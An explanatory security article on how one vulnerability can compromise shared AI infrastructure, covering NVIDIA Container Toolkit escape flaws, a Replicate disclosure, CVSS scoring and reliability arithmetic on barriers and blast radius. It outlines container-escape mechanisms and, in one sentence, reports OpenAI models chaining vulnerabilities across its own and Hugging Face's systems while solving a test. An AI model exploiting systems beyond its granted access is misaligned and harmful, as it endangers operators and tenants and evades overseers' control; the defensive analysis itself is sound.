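# How a Single Vulnerability Can Compromise an AI Software Stack

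## What an AI deployment runs on and what separates its users

An AI software stack is all the software needed to train a model or serve it to users, from the driver that operates the graphics processor (GPU) to the public interface that receives requests. Most organisations assemble it largely from shared parts, many of them open source. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured a reference set of 48 such projects, which brings in 11,508 packages. A vulnerability is a flaw in one of these parts that an attacker can exploit. The damage depends mostly on what that part has permission to do and on who else uses the same machine.

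A customer of a company that rents out GPUs packs a model, its code and its settings into a container image and uploads it. The company starts the image as a container, a group of processes with its own view of files and network. Containers from other customers, called tenants, run on the same machine. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz looked at Hugging Face, Replicate, SAP AI Core and other providers, and found that they tend to work this way, with different customers' applications sharing one GPU. Customers can put almost any program in a container, because the service is meant to run their code. The provider therefore has to keep each program away from other tenants' models, prompts and data, and it does so mostly with ordinary system software that predates the current AI industry.

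### One request, from the gateway to the GPU

Cesarano and Monperrus describe a typical arrangement in which a user's question to the customer's model passes through a gateway called Envoy to vLLM, an inference server.

The gateway receives the request from the network, can check who sent it, and forwards it. It needs no special rights on its machine. An AI gateway, which forwards requests to several model providers, is still valuable to an attacker because it holds the keys to those providers' services and all the traffic passes through it. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026), a report from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, points out that a compromise of a widely used gateway library can put malicious code in the path of every request.

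The next component is the inference server, which loads the model and answers requests to it. It too can run as an ordinary process, but its memory contains the model and every current user's prompts. If an operator leaves the server open to the network without a login, strangers can use the GPU and copy or tamper with the models, according to Yang and colleagues. Some related tools let users build workflows that include their own code, and a missing login there can let a stranger run programs on the machine.

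The inference server relies on a framework such as PyTorch for the model's arithmetic, and on many smaller Python packages. These libraries run inside the server's process with all of its permissions. A package that parses image files is not isolated from the code that handles prompts, so a flaw in the package that lets an attacker run code is as serious as the same flaw in the server.

The server, framework and packages are usually in the same container. Docker, the best-known container tool, runs a container's program as root unless the image or the operator names another user. The root account on the host, the machine whose operating system runs the containers, has full control of that system, but Docker withholds most of those powers from root in a container.

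The container runtime is the host software that creates and starts containers, usually with root privileges on the host. It does this earlier and isn't involved in answering the question.

The host's kernel, the core of the operating system, sits below the container. The server must go through it to open a file or send data over the network. The kernel has full control of the machine, and all the containers on a host share one kernel. The part of the GPU driver that communicates with the card runs inside the kernel with the same power. NVIDIA requires the driver on the host but not the CUDA Toolkit, its kit of programming tools and libraries for GPUs. A tenant's image can therefore include most of the GPU software, but all tenants on the host share its driver. The last layer is the GPU, whose memory contains the model's weights and the intermediate results of whatever is running on it.

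On the machine that runs the model, lower layers of the software stack have more privilege, and more tenants depend on each component. For example, tenants can have separate inference servers but still share the kernel.

### How a container starts

Starting a container involves several programs. On a single machine, the user tells Docker to start it. In a cluster, a group of machines managed as one, the instruction usually comes from Kubernetes, whose control plane decides what runs where. Both can pass the job to containerd, a background service on the host. According to *Runtime V2*, part of containerd's documentation, containerd fetches the image, lays out its files on disk, writes the container's configuration and calls a small helper program, known as a shim, to handle the launch. The shim calls runc, which creates the container.

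runc isolates the new process by placing it in *namespaces*, a Linux kernel feature that lets a process see only its own file tree, list of processes, and network connections. It also assigns the process to *cgroups*, which limit how much memory and processor time it can use. containerd's list of trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parties with different privileges, includes two more kinds of kernel protection: seccomp, which restricts the requests a process may make to the kernel, and access-control systems such as AppArmor and SELinux. The kernel enforces all of these restrictions, and a container has no other isolation of its own.

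Programs that create containers need far more power than the containers themselves. Containerd's maintainers treat access to its main control interface as equivalent to root access on the host, because anyone who can create containers can create one that includes the host's files. Plugins have the same power because no security boundary separates them from the service, so the maintainers ask operators to vet plugins as they would any other code that runs as root.

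By design, a new container normally cannot see the host's devices, including its GPUs. The container's image cannot include everything needed to use a GPU either, because some of NVIDIA's driver libraries must match the driver version in the host's kernel, and the same image may run on many hosts. So a program outside the container, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, has to insert the GPU and the matching libraries, which requires the right to change what the container can see. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a thin wrapper around runc that adds a hook to the container's definition. A hook is a program that the runtime executes at a set point in a container's life. runc runs this one after creating the container and before starting the tenant's program. The hook reads the container's configuration to find which GPUs the container should get, then calls another tool to insert them.

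Wiz observed that the hook works on the container's files from the host's side, before some of the restrictions on a running container apply. The hook has host privileges, but a tenant supplied the files it handles. If it relies on something about those files that the tenant can change, the tenant may gain access to the host. Researchers have found flaws of this kind in the toolkit more than once.

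### Containers and virtual machines

A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs VMs, keeps them apart. If a tenant in a container uses a kernel flaw to take over the kernel, that tenant controls the host and every other container on it. A tenant in a VM who exploits the same flaw controls only the VM's kernel, and needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor or the simulated devices, to get out of the VM.

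The maintainers of containerd call container isolation their primary security boundary and treat bypasses of it as vulnerabilities. Wiz argues that containers are not a strong barrier, and that a service with many tenants should have at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation. These positions are compatible because the maintainers promise to fix vulnerabilities in the boundary, while Wiz advises operators to plan for the period before a fix. Virtual machines have vulnerabilities too, but they usually expose less shared code for a tenant to attack.

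Real deployments often run containers inside a VM. The VM is then the containers' host, so an attacker who escapes from a container controls the VM and not the physical machine. Whether this protects other tenants depends on how the provider assigns tenants to VMs. If each tenant has its own VM, an escape exposes only that tenant's data. If twenty tenants share a VM, the hypervisor does not separate them from each other.

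### CVE identifiers and CVSS scores

Published flaws have identifiers such as CVE-2025-23266. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a CVE identifier as unique to one specific vulnerability, so that different parties can be sure they are discussing the same thing. Organisations called numbering authorities, often the makers of the affected products, assign the identifiers and write the public records. NVIDIA assigned CVE-2025-23266 to a flaw in its own Container Toolkit.

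Most records also give a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10. FIRST, the US non-profit that maintains the system, explains version 3.1 in its *User Guide* (2019). The base score combines how hard the attack is (where the attacker must be, what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, whether a victim has to do something) with the harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and services. It also includes a value called *scope*. According to *Scope*, published by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, scope is "changed" when a flaw can affect resources beyond the privileges intended for the vulnerable component. One of FIRST's examples is a flaw in a VM that lets an attacker read or delete files on the host. The scope changes because one authority controls access within the VM and another controls access to the host. If a malicious document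 uses a flaw in a PDF reader to damage other files on the same computer, the scope is unchanged because the reader and the files fall under a single authority.

For shared AI services, this mark is often more informative than the number. In the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), NVIDIA rated the flaw 9.0 with scope changed and judged that an attacker needs only low privileges and no action by a victim. A tenant with an ordinary account fits that description fairly well. Newer records may lack the mark because CVSS version 4.0 dropped it. *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that the new version splits the impact ratings into two groups, one for the vulnerable system and one for the systems beyond it.

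Assessors can score the same flaw differently. For CVE-2024-0132, an earlier flaw in the same toolkit, OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) gives a rating of 9.0, while Aqua Security's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) gives 8.3, the rating of the US National Vulnerability Database. The 9.0 rating is based on an attack that is easy but requires low privileges. The database's analysts considered the attack difficult but thought it required no privileges. Both ratings list the scope as changed. In April 2026, after submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, the US standards agency NIST (2026), which runs the database, stopped routinely adding its own score where the numbering authority had already supplied one. As a result, the vendor's own rating may now be the only one for many flaws.

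The base score also does not measure how likely an attack is. A separate figure, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. For CVE-2024-0132, OpenCVE shows an EPSS of about 5% in July 2025 and 37.1% later, with no change in the severity score. The base score is the same for a researcher's workstation as for a server with fifty tenants, though FIRST provides additional metrics that operators can use to adjust it for local conditions.

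### Code execution, host control and access to other tenants

Reports of flaws in AI infrastructure often treat three outcomes as one, though each needs separate evidence. The mildest is code execution inside a container. Customers of the GPU service pay to run code this way, so it is not a breach when they do it. It is a serious breach if an outsider does it by sending requests to somebody else's inference server, because the attacker can then read that server's model, its users' prompts and any passwords or keys in the container.

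Control of the host requires a container escape, in which code inside a container gains access to the host. An attacker with root on the host can read and change what is in every container there. In a 2025 report on CVE-2025-23266, Wiz warns that one customer of a managed AI cloud could reach the data and models of all the others on the same hardware. The host may also store secrets for the cloud's control systems, which Wiz warned an attacker could use to reach customers elsewhere in the service. On a single-user workstation, the same escape exposes that user's files, but there are no other tenants.

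An attacker can sometimes reach other tenants without controlling the host. In one case, Wiz uploaded a malicious model to Replicate, a company that runs customers' models, and ran code in the model's container. Wiz wrote that an attacker could have used the flaw to reach the prompts and results of all the platform's customers (quoted in The Hacker News, 2024). *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke of Replicate, explains that each model container shared a network namespace with a trusted helper process, whose traffic to the rest of Replicate was unencrypted. A model could read the helper's secrets from that traffic. The separation between the processes held, and the disclosure describes no takeover of the host. Replicate removed the network privileges the attack needed from model containers within a day of speaking with Wiz, later encrypted the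 traffic, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

The table gives the usual position of each layer on a machine where tenants share a kernel and the operator has added no further barriers.

| Layer | Usual privilege | What a compromise exposes by default |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Ordinary process that holds keys | Requests and replies in transit; the keys |
| Inference server | Ordinary process, or root inside its container | Its models, its users' prompts, credentials in the container |
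| Framework and packages | Same as the inference server | Same as the inference server |
| Container runtime and GPU hook | Root on the host | The host and every container on it |
| Kernel and GPU driver | Full control of the host | The host and every container on it |
| GPU | Hardware that runs the tenants' computations | Models and data in its memory |
| Control plane | Authority over the cluster | Potentially every host and tenant in the cluster |

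## How one flaw comes to be enough

Most flaws in an AI software stack do limited damage by themselves. Four conditions can let one flaw compromise a host or many tenants' data: an attacker can get in through any one of many components, the flawed component has more privilege than the people who supply its input, many systems run that component, and no independent barrier protects the system if it fails. An entry point and excess privilege are enough to compromise one machine. Shared software increases the number of victims, and the lack of a second barrier makes an attack more likely to succeed.

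### Many possible entry points

Suppose that attackers can reach *n* components of a service, and that component *i* lets one in during a given year with probability p*i*. The chance that it holds for the year is 1 − p*i*. If the components fail independently, the chance that they all hold is the product of these numbers, and the chance that at least one lets an attacker in is:

P = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn)

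Engineers call a system that fails as soon as any part fails a series system. In a hypothetical stack of ten components, each with an independent 2% chance a year of letting an attacker in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%. Making one component completely safe only lowers that to 16.6%. Removing five components, or halving the risk of every one, lowers it to about 9.6%.

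The value of *n* for a real service is hard to determine. The 48 projects that Cesarano and Monperrus measured declare 4,664 direct dependencies and contain about 392 million lines of code when all 11,508 packages are included. If each package had a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of letting an attacker in, the formula would give about 11%. At 1 in 10,000, it would give 68%. Neither figure is an estimate for a real deployment, because many packages never handle input from outsiders. The result depends heavily on small probabilities that nobody has measured.

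Some security specialists object to using probabilities because attacks are deliberate. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that the system's owner still doesn't know when the next successful attack will come. They accept that the probabilities are often educated guesses. The numbers are mainly useful for comparing designs, since one design can be safer than another over a wide range of guesses.

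Assuming that the components fail independently can understate the chance of entry only slightly. The calculated P is 18.3%, and the worst case is 20%, which would require that no two of the ten components ever failed in the same year. If they always failed in the same years, P would be only 2%.

### Programs with more authority than their users

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which turned users' source code into runnable programs, recorded statistics about how people used the programming language. So that it could save them, the staff gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory, where the company also kept its billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed this because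 the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for both the user and the company, with some authority from each. It could not indicate which authority it was using for a particular file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it and became unsafe only when the compiler received the extra right. To notice this, somebody would have had to re-examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

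The obvious repairs did not work well. Blocking output to the billing file would have left other sensitive files in the directory exposed, while blocking output to the whole directory would have stopped users who had a legitimate reason to put output there. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it.

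The same mistake in a program without extra privileges would have let users overwrite only files they could already change. The programs to check in an AI stack are therefore those that run with high privileges and process input from someone with fewer, such as the NVIDIA Container Toolkit's hook.

### Many systems with the same flaw

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) compared the world's computers to a monoculture, a farm with only one crop, which a single disease can destroy. The paper criticized Microsoft, and its publisher was a trade association that had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against the company. Windows then accounted for 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States. Worms such as Slammer could spread rapidly because nearly all machines had the same vulnerabilities. A patch for the flaw that Slammer exploited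 had existed for six months, but many users had not installed it.

"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" distinguished between redundancy and diversity. Spare computers protect a service against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that works on all of them. Protection against such an attack requires different kinds of computer. The report proposed that no operating system should make up more than 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in a government.

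Bruce Schneier, who had co-written the 2003 report, later found three faults in this argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). First, computers that run the same software still differ in their firewalls, settings and patches, and the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity requires money and expertise, and one operating system that experts have locked down is much safer than two that less expert staff maintain. Third, two systems add little diversity over one, and a network that runs both is open to attacks on either.

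Some more invented figures show where the two positions conflict. Suppose a company runs all its servers on one system and has a 2% chance each year of losing them all to a single flaw. If it divides the servers equally between two systems with independent 2% risks, the chance of losing at least half rises to almost 4%, but the chance of losing everything falls to 0.04%. Diversity in this case makes total loss rarer and partial loss more common, while the average loss stays at 2% of the servers a year. But if an attacker in one half can get into the other, the chance of losing everything is almost 4%, and the company would have been better off with one system.

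*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider and Birman, 2008), a workshop report for the US Air Force, came to a similar view. The Air Force wanted to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers, and the report recommended going ahead. Schneider and Birman thought that configuration mistakes were probably the most common way for attackers to get in, and that a single, carefully built configuration would have fewer of them. But using the same software everywhere would also make any programming flaw in it more damaging. To reduce that risk, they suggested artificial diversity, in which each computer arranges the same program differently in memory, so that an attack written for one arrangement usually fails on another. This protection is only probabilistic, and a failed attack may still crash the program.

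Operators of AI services often have little choice about using shared software. Wiz calls the NVIDIA Container Toolkit the industry standard and says many AI platforms and virtual machine images come with it preinstalled. An operator with NVIDIA hardware probably gains more from patching quickly and putting a different kind of barrier behind the toolkit than from looking for an alternative.

### A second barrier and the assumption of independence

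Suppose an attacker who gets past the ten components in the earlier example meets a second barrier, which fails 5% of the time. If the two failures are independent, the chance that an attacker gets past both in a year is 18.3% × 5%, or about 0.9%. Now suppose 10% of the first failures also defeat the second barrier, perhaps because the same stolen password opens both. In the other 90%, the second barrier still fails 5% of the time. The chance of getting past both is then 18.3% × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05), or about 2.7%, which is about three times as high.

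About 1.8 percentage points of that 2.7% come from the shared cause. Even if the operator made the second barrier perfect against everything else, those 1.8 points would remain. Finding out what the two barriers have in common is therefore more useful here than strengthening the second one.

Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure. A common measure is the beta factor, the probability that when one part fails, a shared cause has made the others fail as well. In the example it is 0.1. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) reports values between 0.07 and 0.4 from an earlier study of hardware, and describes the data as scanty. This literature gives no comparable figures for AI infrastructure, but the hardware range gives some idea of how much the result can vary.

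| Second barrier (illustrative) | Chance that an attacker gets past everything in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 18.3% |
| Fails 5% of the time, independently | 0.9% |
| The same, with a beta factor of 0.07 | 2.1% |
| The same, with a beta factor of 0.1 | 2.7% |
| The same, with a beta factor of 0.4 | 7.9% |

Building the barriers separately does not make them independent. Littlewood describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of one program. In several instances, many versions had the same fault. One explanation is that some inputs are difficult for every programmer, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

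Attacks also vary in difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for two intrusion detectors, A and B, that applies to other barriers as well. If QA and QB are their average chances of failing against an attack, then:

P(both fail) = QA × QB + covariance

The covariance is positive when the attacks that tend to defeat A also tend to defeat B. Suppose that 90% of attacks are ordinary and defeat each barrier 1% of the time, while 10% are expert and defeat each barrier 41% of the time. Each barrier then fails against 5% of attacks on average. Both barriers fail against 1.7% of attacks, nearly seven times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying the averages, even though they fail independently against any particular attack. Expert attacks account for almost all of these double failures.

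The covariance can also be negative, which is better than independence. Designers can aim for this by making each barrier strongest against the attacks most likely to get through the other. A second container on the same kernel does this badly, and a virtual machine does it better.

Some services have no second barrier. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), an audit of companies that rent out GPUs, defines a bad design as one in which a single mistake can immediately expose other tenants. On several providers, the audit's test code escaped from a container and gained root on a virtual machine, but the virtual machine still separated it from the physical host.

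### Blast radius as a graph

The blast radius of a component is everything an attacker can reach after compromising it. One way to find it is to draw a graph in which each component is a node, and an arrow runs from A to B if someone who controls A can use its privileges or credentials to read or control B. The blast radius of A is every node reachable from A by following the arrows.

In Cesarano and Monperrus's graph, by contrast, an arrow from A to B means that project A uses project B. The graph is useful for tracing how malicious code gets into a stack, since code in B can end up in A, but it doesn't show what that code could do once it is running there.

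A small example cluster has one control plane and three hosts, each running containers for four tenants. The container software has an unpatched escape flaw, so an arrow runs from each container to its host. Root on a host gives control of its containers, so arrows run from each host to its four tenants. For convenience, the operator has stored an administrator's credential for the control plane on every host, which adds an arrow from each host to the control plane. The control plane decides what runs on the hosts, so it has arrows to all three.

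An attacker who starts in one container can take over its host, use the credential to control the cluster, and from there reach the other two hosts, so all twelve tenants are in the blast radius. Suppose the operator replaces the credential with one that only lets a host report on its own jobs. This removes the arrow from the hosts to the control plane, and the same attack reaches only one host and its four tenants. The escape flaw is still there, and patching it would remove the arrow from the container to the host, leaving only the tenant whose container the attacker started in exposed.

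Removing an arrow helps only if no other path leads to the same place. At one provider, Nanos and colleagues learned that a single infrastructure key gave root on every host in a cluster. If the hosts in the example held such a key, an attacker could move from one to another without going through the control plane. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem with the internet's 13 root name servers. Because the servers are far apart, a fire at one site leaves the others working. But if an attacker can corrupt the whole set by corrupting one server, having 13 makes things worse, because the set has become a series system, which fails when any one part fails. Likewise, a cluster of identical hosts that share one key can survive a hardware failure on one host, but an attacker who steals the key from any host can take over all of them.

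The number of tenants sharing a pool of hosts also matters. Suppose an attacker has a 2.7% chance of getting through each year, as in the earlier example, and can then reach every tenant in the pool. The expected number of tenants exposed each year is about 1.1 in a pool of 40 and about 0.11 in a pool of 4.

Splitting 40 tenants into ten pools of 4 doesn't automatically give a provider the whole tenfold reduction. If each pool has its own 2.7% risk, the expected number of exposed tenants is still 1.1, although a single breach now exposes 4 tenants instead of 40. The expected number falls only if the split doesn't lead to more successful attacks. For example, a malicious customer with one account can attack only the pool that contains it. The pools must also be separate in the graph, so that no credential on one pool's hosts gives access to another pool.

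### One flaw or a chain

Many famous "single flaw" cases needed a second weakness. CVE-2024-0132, the flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit that Wiz disclosed in 2024, let an attacker read the host's files, which was enough to expose other tenants' data. To take control of the host, the attacker also needed the container runtime's control socket, a local channel that programs use to send commands to the runtime. The attacker could reach the socket through the exposed file system and use it despite having read-only access. In the graph, one arrow runs from the container to the host's files and another from the socket to root on the host.

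According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, the following year's toolkit flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was enough by itself to give a malicious container root access on the host. An attacker would still have needed secrets stored on the host to reach the provider's control systems.

When one flaw is enough, the operator can only patch it or have another barrier behind it. A chain gives the operator more choice, because removing any link breaks it. But a chain of two weaknesses can be almost as likely as the first weakness alone if the second is common. The runtime's socket was an ordinary part of the host, so an attacker who had the first flaw could almost always take the second step.

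Weaknesses that look minor separately can also be serious in combination. Nanos and colleagues tested a provider using two tenants of their own and found that old software and several configuration errors together let them run code from one tenant on the other's machines. Finding such combinations used to take a skilled person. In July 2026, OpenAI said its models had chained vulnerabilities across its own research systems and those of Hugging Face while trying to solve a test.

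Severity scores can understate the danger of a chain because each one rates a single flaw. FIRST has guidance for scoring chains, though not a formal metric. The analyst combines how easy the first flaw is to exploit with how much harm the second can do. In FIRST's example, one flaw lets a remote attacker run code with limited effect if a user cooperates, and the other gives full control to anyone who already has a local account. The CVSS formula scores them 6.3 and 7.8 separately and 8.8 as a chain. An operator who reserves urgent patching for flaws rated 8 or higher would leave both in place.

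## Flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit is the sort of program Hardy warned about, because it has authority over the host and processes files and settings from people who don't. NVIDIA disclosed at least seven flaws in it between September 2024 and July 2026. According to NVIDIA, four of them could lead to code execution and higher privileges, and one of those four existed because an earlier patch was incomplete.

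Wiz's researchers first wanted to know whether customers who share a GPU could read each other's models, prompts or datasets through it. They put that research aside when they saw how many possible ways there were to escape a container through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit.

### What the toolkit does on the host

The toolkit adds GPU devices and driver libraries to a container by *mounting* them, which makes a file or directory visible at a second location without copying it. Most of these files come from the host, so a tenant can't tamper with them beforehand.

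Other mounts have both their source and destination inside the container. They support forward compatibility, which, according to kidbomb's blog post *NVIDIA Container Escape CVE 2025-23266 (aka NVIDIAEscape)*, lets a container with a newer version of CUDA run on a host with a slightly older driver if certain compatibility libraries are present. An image can include those libraries. Older versions of the toolkit also mounted them in the directory where the container's programs look for libraries by default, so users didn't have to configure anything.

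In these mounts, the source and the destination both belong to the tenant, but a root process on the host performs the mount. The top of the tenant's file system is an ordinary directory several levels down in the host's. The toolkit therefore has to translate every path and make sure that the result stays inside the tenant's directory, which Wiz calls tricky to implement. Symbolic links, which are small files that redirect to another path, are a large part of the difficulty because the same link can lead to different places for a program in the container and a program on the host.

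### CVE-2024-0132: paths that changed after the check

Wiz reported the first flaw to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.16.2, released on 26 September. The flaw was a "time-of-check time-of-use" race, in which a program checks something, such as where a path leads, and later acts on the result without checking that it is still true.

The toolkit first searched the image for compatibility libraries, resolved each path to a location inside the container, and stored the results in a list. It then mounted the libraries from that list one by one. Each mount changed the file tree, which the tenant had designed. Wiz showed that an image could use an early mount to redirect a later path out of the container to the top of the host's file system. The toolkit then mounted the host's files in the container. It also assumed, without checking, that everything it found was an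 ordinary file.

Wiz's attack didn't need lucky timing, although the word "race" suggests it would, because the toolkit's own work made the change at the right moment. This fits the 9.0 rating, which is based on the attack being easy, better than the National Vulnerability Database's 8.3, which is based on it being difficult.

The container could only read the host's files, but it could still use the runtime's control socket, because sending a message to a running service doesn't alter a file. Wiz used the socket to start a second container with unrestricted access to the host. That container could change any file, watch network traffic and inspect running programs.

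The danger depended on whose container images a host ran. Even a developer's workstation was at risk if the developer downloaded a malicious image. Wiz noted that a host's exposure to the internet made little difference, because the attack arrives inside the image.

Wiz found that the flaw was exploitable on several cloud providers' services. In some cases, an attacker could take over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by several tenants. Wiz doesn't name the providers or describe how an attacker could get from one host to the rest of the cluster, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the toolkit and how much from credentials that the operators had left on their hosts. According to Wiz, Amazon said that the flaw also affected its managed Kubernetes service and Bottlerocket, its operating system for containers, and released new versions of both.

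Google's gVisor is a sandbox that handles many of a container's requests itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel. Wiz confirmed that a malicious image could still bring the host's files into the sandbox, because gVisor restricts the tenant's program and the mounting was done by a trusted program on the host. The second step, using a socket to gain full control of the host, was less reliable under gVisor, and the attacker might have to adapt it on some Linux distributions. Providers whose hosts store other customers' models are still at risk, since an attacker who can read the files can steal the models.

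CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, published a warning, *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024), the day after the patch. CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) came out a week after the patch and advised administrators to update immediately.

### The incomplete patch and CVE-2025-23359

NVIDIA's patch did not fully fix the flaw, so administrators who updated were still vulnerable. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reports that the company found the remaining weakness while reviewing the patch. Wiz credits NVIDIA's own security team with noticing the problem. Wiz says it withheld the technical details of the original flaw because the patch was incomplete. NVIDIA published the remaining flaw as CVE-2025-23359 on 12 February 2025, more than four months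 after the first patch.

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* show that version 1.17.0 had meanwhile fixed a related flaw, CVE-2024-0134, in which symbolic links created as a container started could lead outside it.

NVIDIA changed its approach for CVE-2025-23359. Version 1.17.4 stopped mounting the image's compatibility libraries by default, so in normal use the toolkit no longer had any such paths to check. But some applications depended on the old behaviour. In its record of the flaw, reproduced by the European vulnerability database GCVE (2025), NVIDIA suggests that users who need the libraries add their location to the container's own search settings. The search then happens inside the container with the tenant's privileges, so a misleading link can't lead to anything the tenant couldn't already open. NVIDIA warns that this may cause problems when the same image runs on hosts with different driver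 versions.

Operators can also turn the old behaviour back on, which reintroduces the flaw. A scanner that checks only version numbers would report such a host as safe.

The ratings for the bypass are odd. NVIDIA gave it 8.3 on the basis that the attack is difficult and needs some action by a victim, but the original flaw, which had the same effect, was rated 9.0. GCVE also lists the National Vulnerability Database's score of 8.1, which treats the scope as unchanged. That treatment is hard to defend for a flaw that gives a container access to the host's files, since FIRST's example of a changed scope is a virtual machine that gains access to files on its host.

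### CVE-2025-23266: settings that a hook inherited

Version 1.17.5 used a new, dedicated hook to restore forward compatibility. The hook gave attackers a more direct route to the host than the old mounts had. Wiz won $30,000 for demonstrating an attack on it at the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking competition in May 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July and fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8.

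A Linux program starts with a set of environment variables, which are named settings that it normally inherits from the program that started it. The maker of an image can define variables for the program in the container, and Docker copies them into the container's configuration. Some variables affect how Linux loads a program. For example, they can make Linux load extra code before the program's own code runs. Developers use this for debugging.

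Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) attributes the flaw to a lack of restrictions on environment variables before the hook started. As kidbomb explains, the toolkit added its hook to the container's configuration without giving the hook any variables of its own, so the hook inherited its parent's, including those set by the image. The hook was an NVIDIA program that ran with root privileges on the host. A tenant could use the inherited variables to make it load a library from the tenant's image, and the library's code then ran with root privileges too.

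Linux defends against this trick by ignoring such settings when an ordinary user starts a program that gains extra privileges. Otherwise, any user could hijack the program. The defence did not apply to the hook because its parent already had root privileges, so the hook gained no extra privileges when it started.

The standard for container hooks already offered a way to avoid the problem. According to Wiz, an older type of hook runs in a clean context, while the type that NVIDIA used here inherits the image's variables unless the hook's configuration provides others. In version 1.17.8, NVIDIA gave each hook its own list containing a single debugging variable, and kidbomb found that this list replaces the inherited variables. NVIDIA's release notes for that version mention the debugging variable but not the flaw. Operators who could not upgrade immediately could disable the compatibility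 hook.

It is less clear which installations an attacker could have exploited. To reproduce the attack on version 1.17.7, kidbomb had to change a compatibility setting before the hook would run. This agrees with NVIDIA's notes, which show that 1.17.7 introduced a different default method of forward compatibility. Some hosts running 1.17.7 may therefore have been safe by default, although NVIDIA lists the version as vulnerable without qualification.

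Sources also differ on whether version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, NVIDIA's tool for installing the toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster, is vulnerable. Wiz lists that version as affected, but SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* lists it as the fixed version, which matches NVIDIA's record.

### CVE-2026-24260: another race, with few details

On 1 July 2026, NVIDIA disclosed another check-then-use race. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* gives it a score of 8.5 and lists versions through 1.19.0 as affected, with a fix in 1.19.1. The score reflects an attack that is difficult but requires only low privileges and no action by a victim, and that can affect components beyond the vulnerable one. Red Hat offers no workaround, so operators have to upgrade or rely on another barrier. Amazon Linux users got the fix on 20 July with the release of AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-297*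 (2026).

NVIDIA's two-sentence public description, which OpenCVE (2026) reproduces, gives the type of flaw and lists code execution, higher privileges and data tampering as possible effects. It doesn't identify the object that the toolkit checks and later uses, or specify whether an attacker needs a second weakness such as the control socket. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) adds that the GPU Operator is affected through version 26.3.1. The change list for the repaired version, in NewReleases' *github NVIDIA/nvidia-container-toolkit v1.19.1*, covers device discovery, configuration paths and similar matters but mentions no security fix.

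Withholding details, as Wiz also did in 2024, gives operators time to patch before attackers learn how the flaw works. But operators who can't patch have no way to judge whether their particular setup is at risk.

### When the Container Device Interface helped

NVIDIA said that the 2024 flaw and its bypass did not affect users of the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way of describing what a container needs in order to use a device. The host prepares a specification that lists the device files, the libraries and any hooks to run, and the container software follows it. In the toolkit's older *legacy* mode, the hook works out what to mount while the container is starting, partly by searching the image. Wiz confirmed that CDI avoids the vulnerable code entirely. Podman, an alternative to Docker, can request devices through CDI without the toolkit's wrapper.

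CDI did not protect against CVE-2025-23266. A CDI specification can still call hooks, and NVIDIA's *Overview* lists a separate program for these hooks among the toolkit's components. According to GCVE, the flaw affected all versions up to 1.17.7, but versions before 1.17.5 were affected only in CDI mode. This is probably because legacy mode did not use the vulnerable type of hook until NVIDIA added the compatibility hook in 1.17.5.

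On version 1.17.4, the 2025 flaw affected CDI mode but not legacy mode. An operator who had adopted CDI to defend against the first flaw could therefore have been worse off in 2025 than one who still used legacy mode.

NVIDIA hasn't published which modes CVE-2026-24260 affects. In its descriptions of the two earlier races, it said that CDI users were safe, but it didn't say so for this one. According to NVIDIA, version 1.18.0 made CDI the default and deprecated legacy mode, so hosts with versions 1.18.0 to 1.19.0 use CDI unless somebody has chosen otherwise, and their operators have no published reason to think that it protects them from this flaw.

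| Flaw | What the toolkit relied on | Privilege it held | Fix | Affected modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
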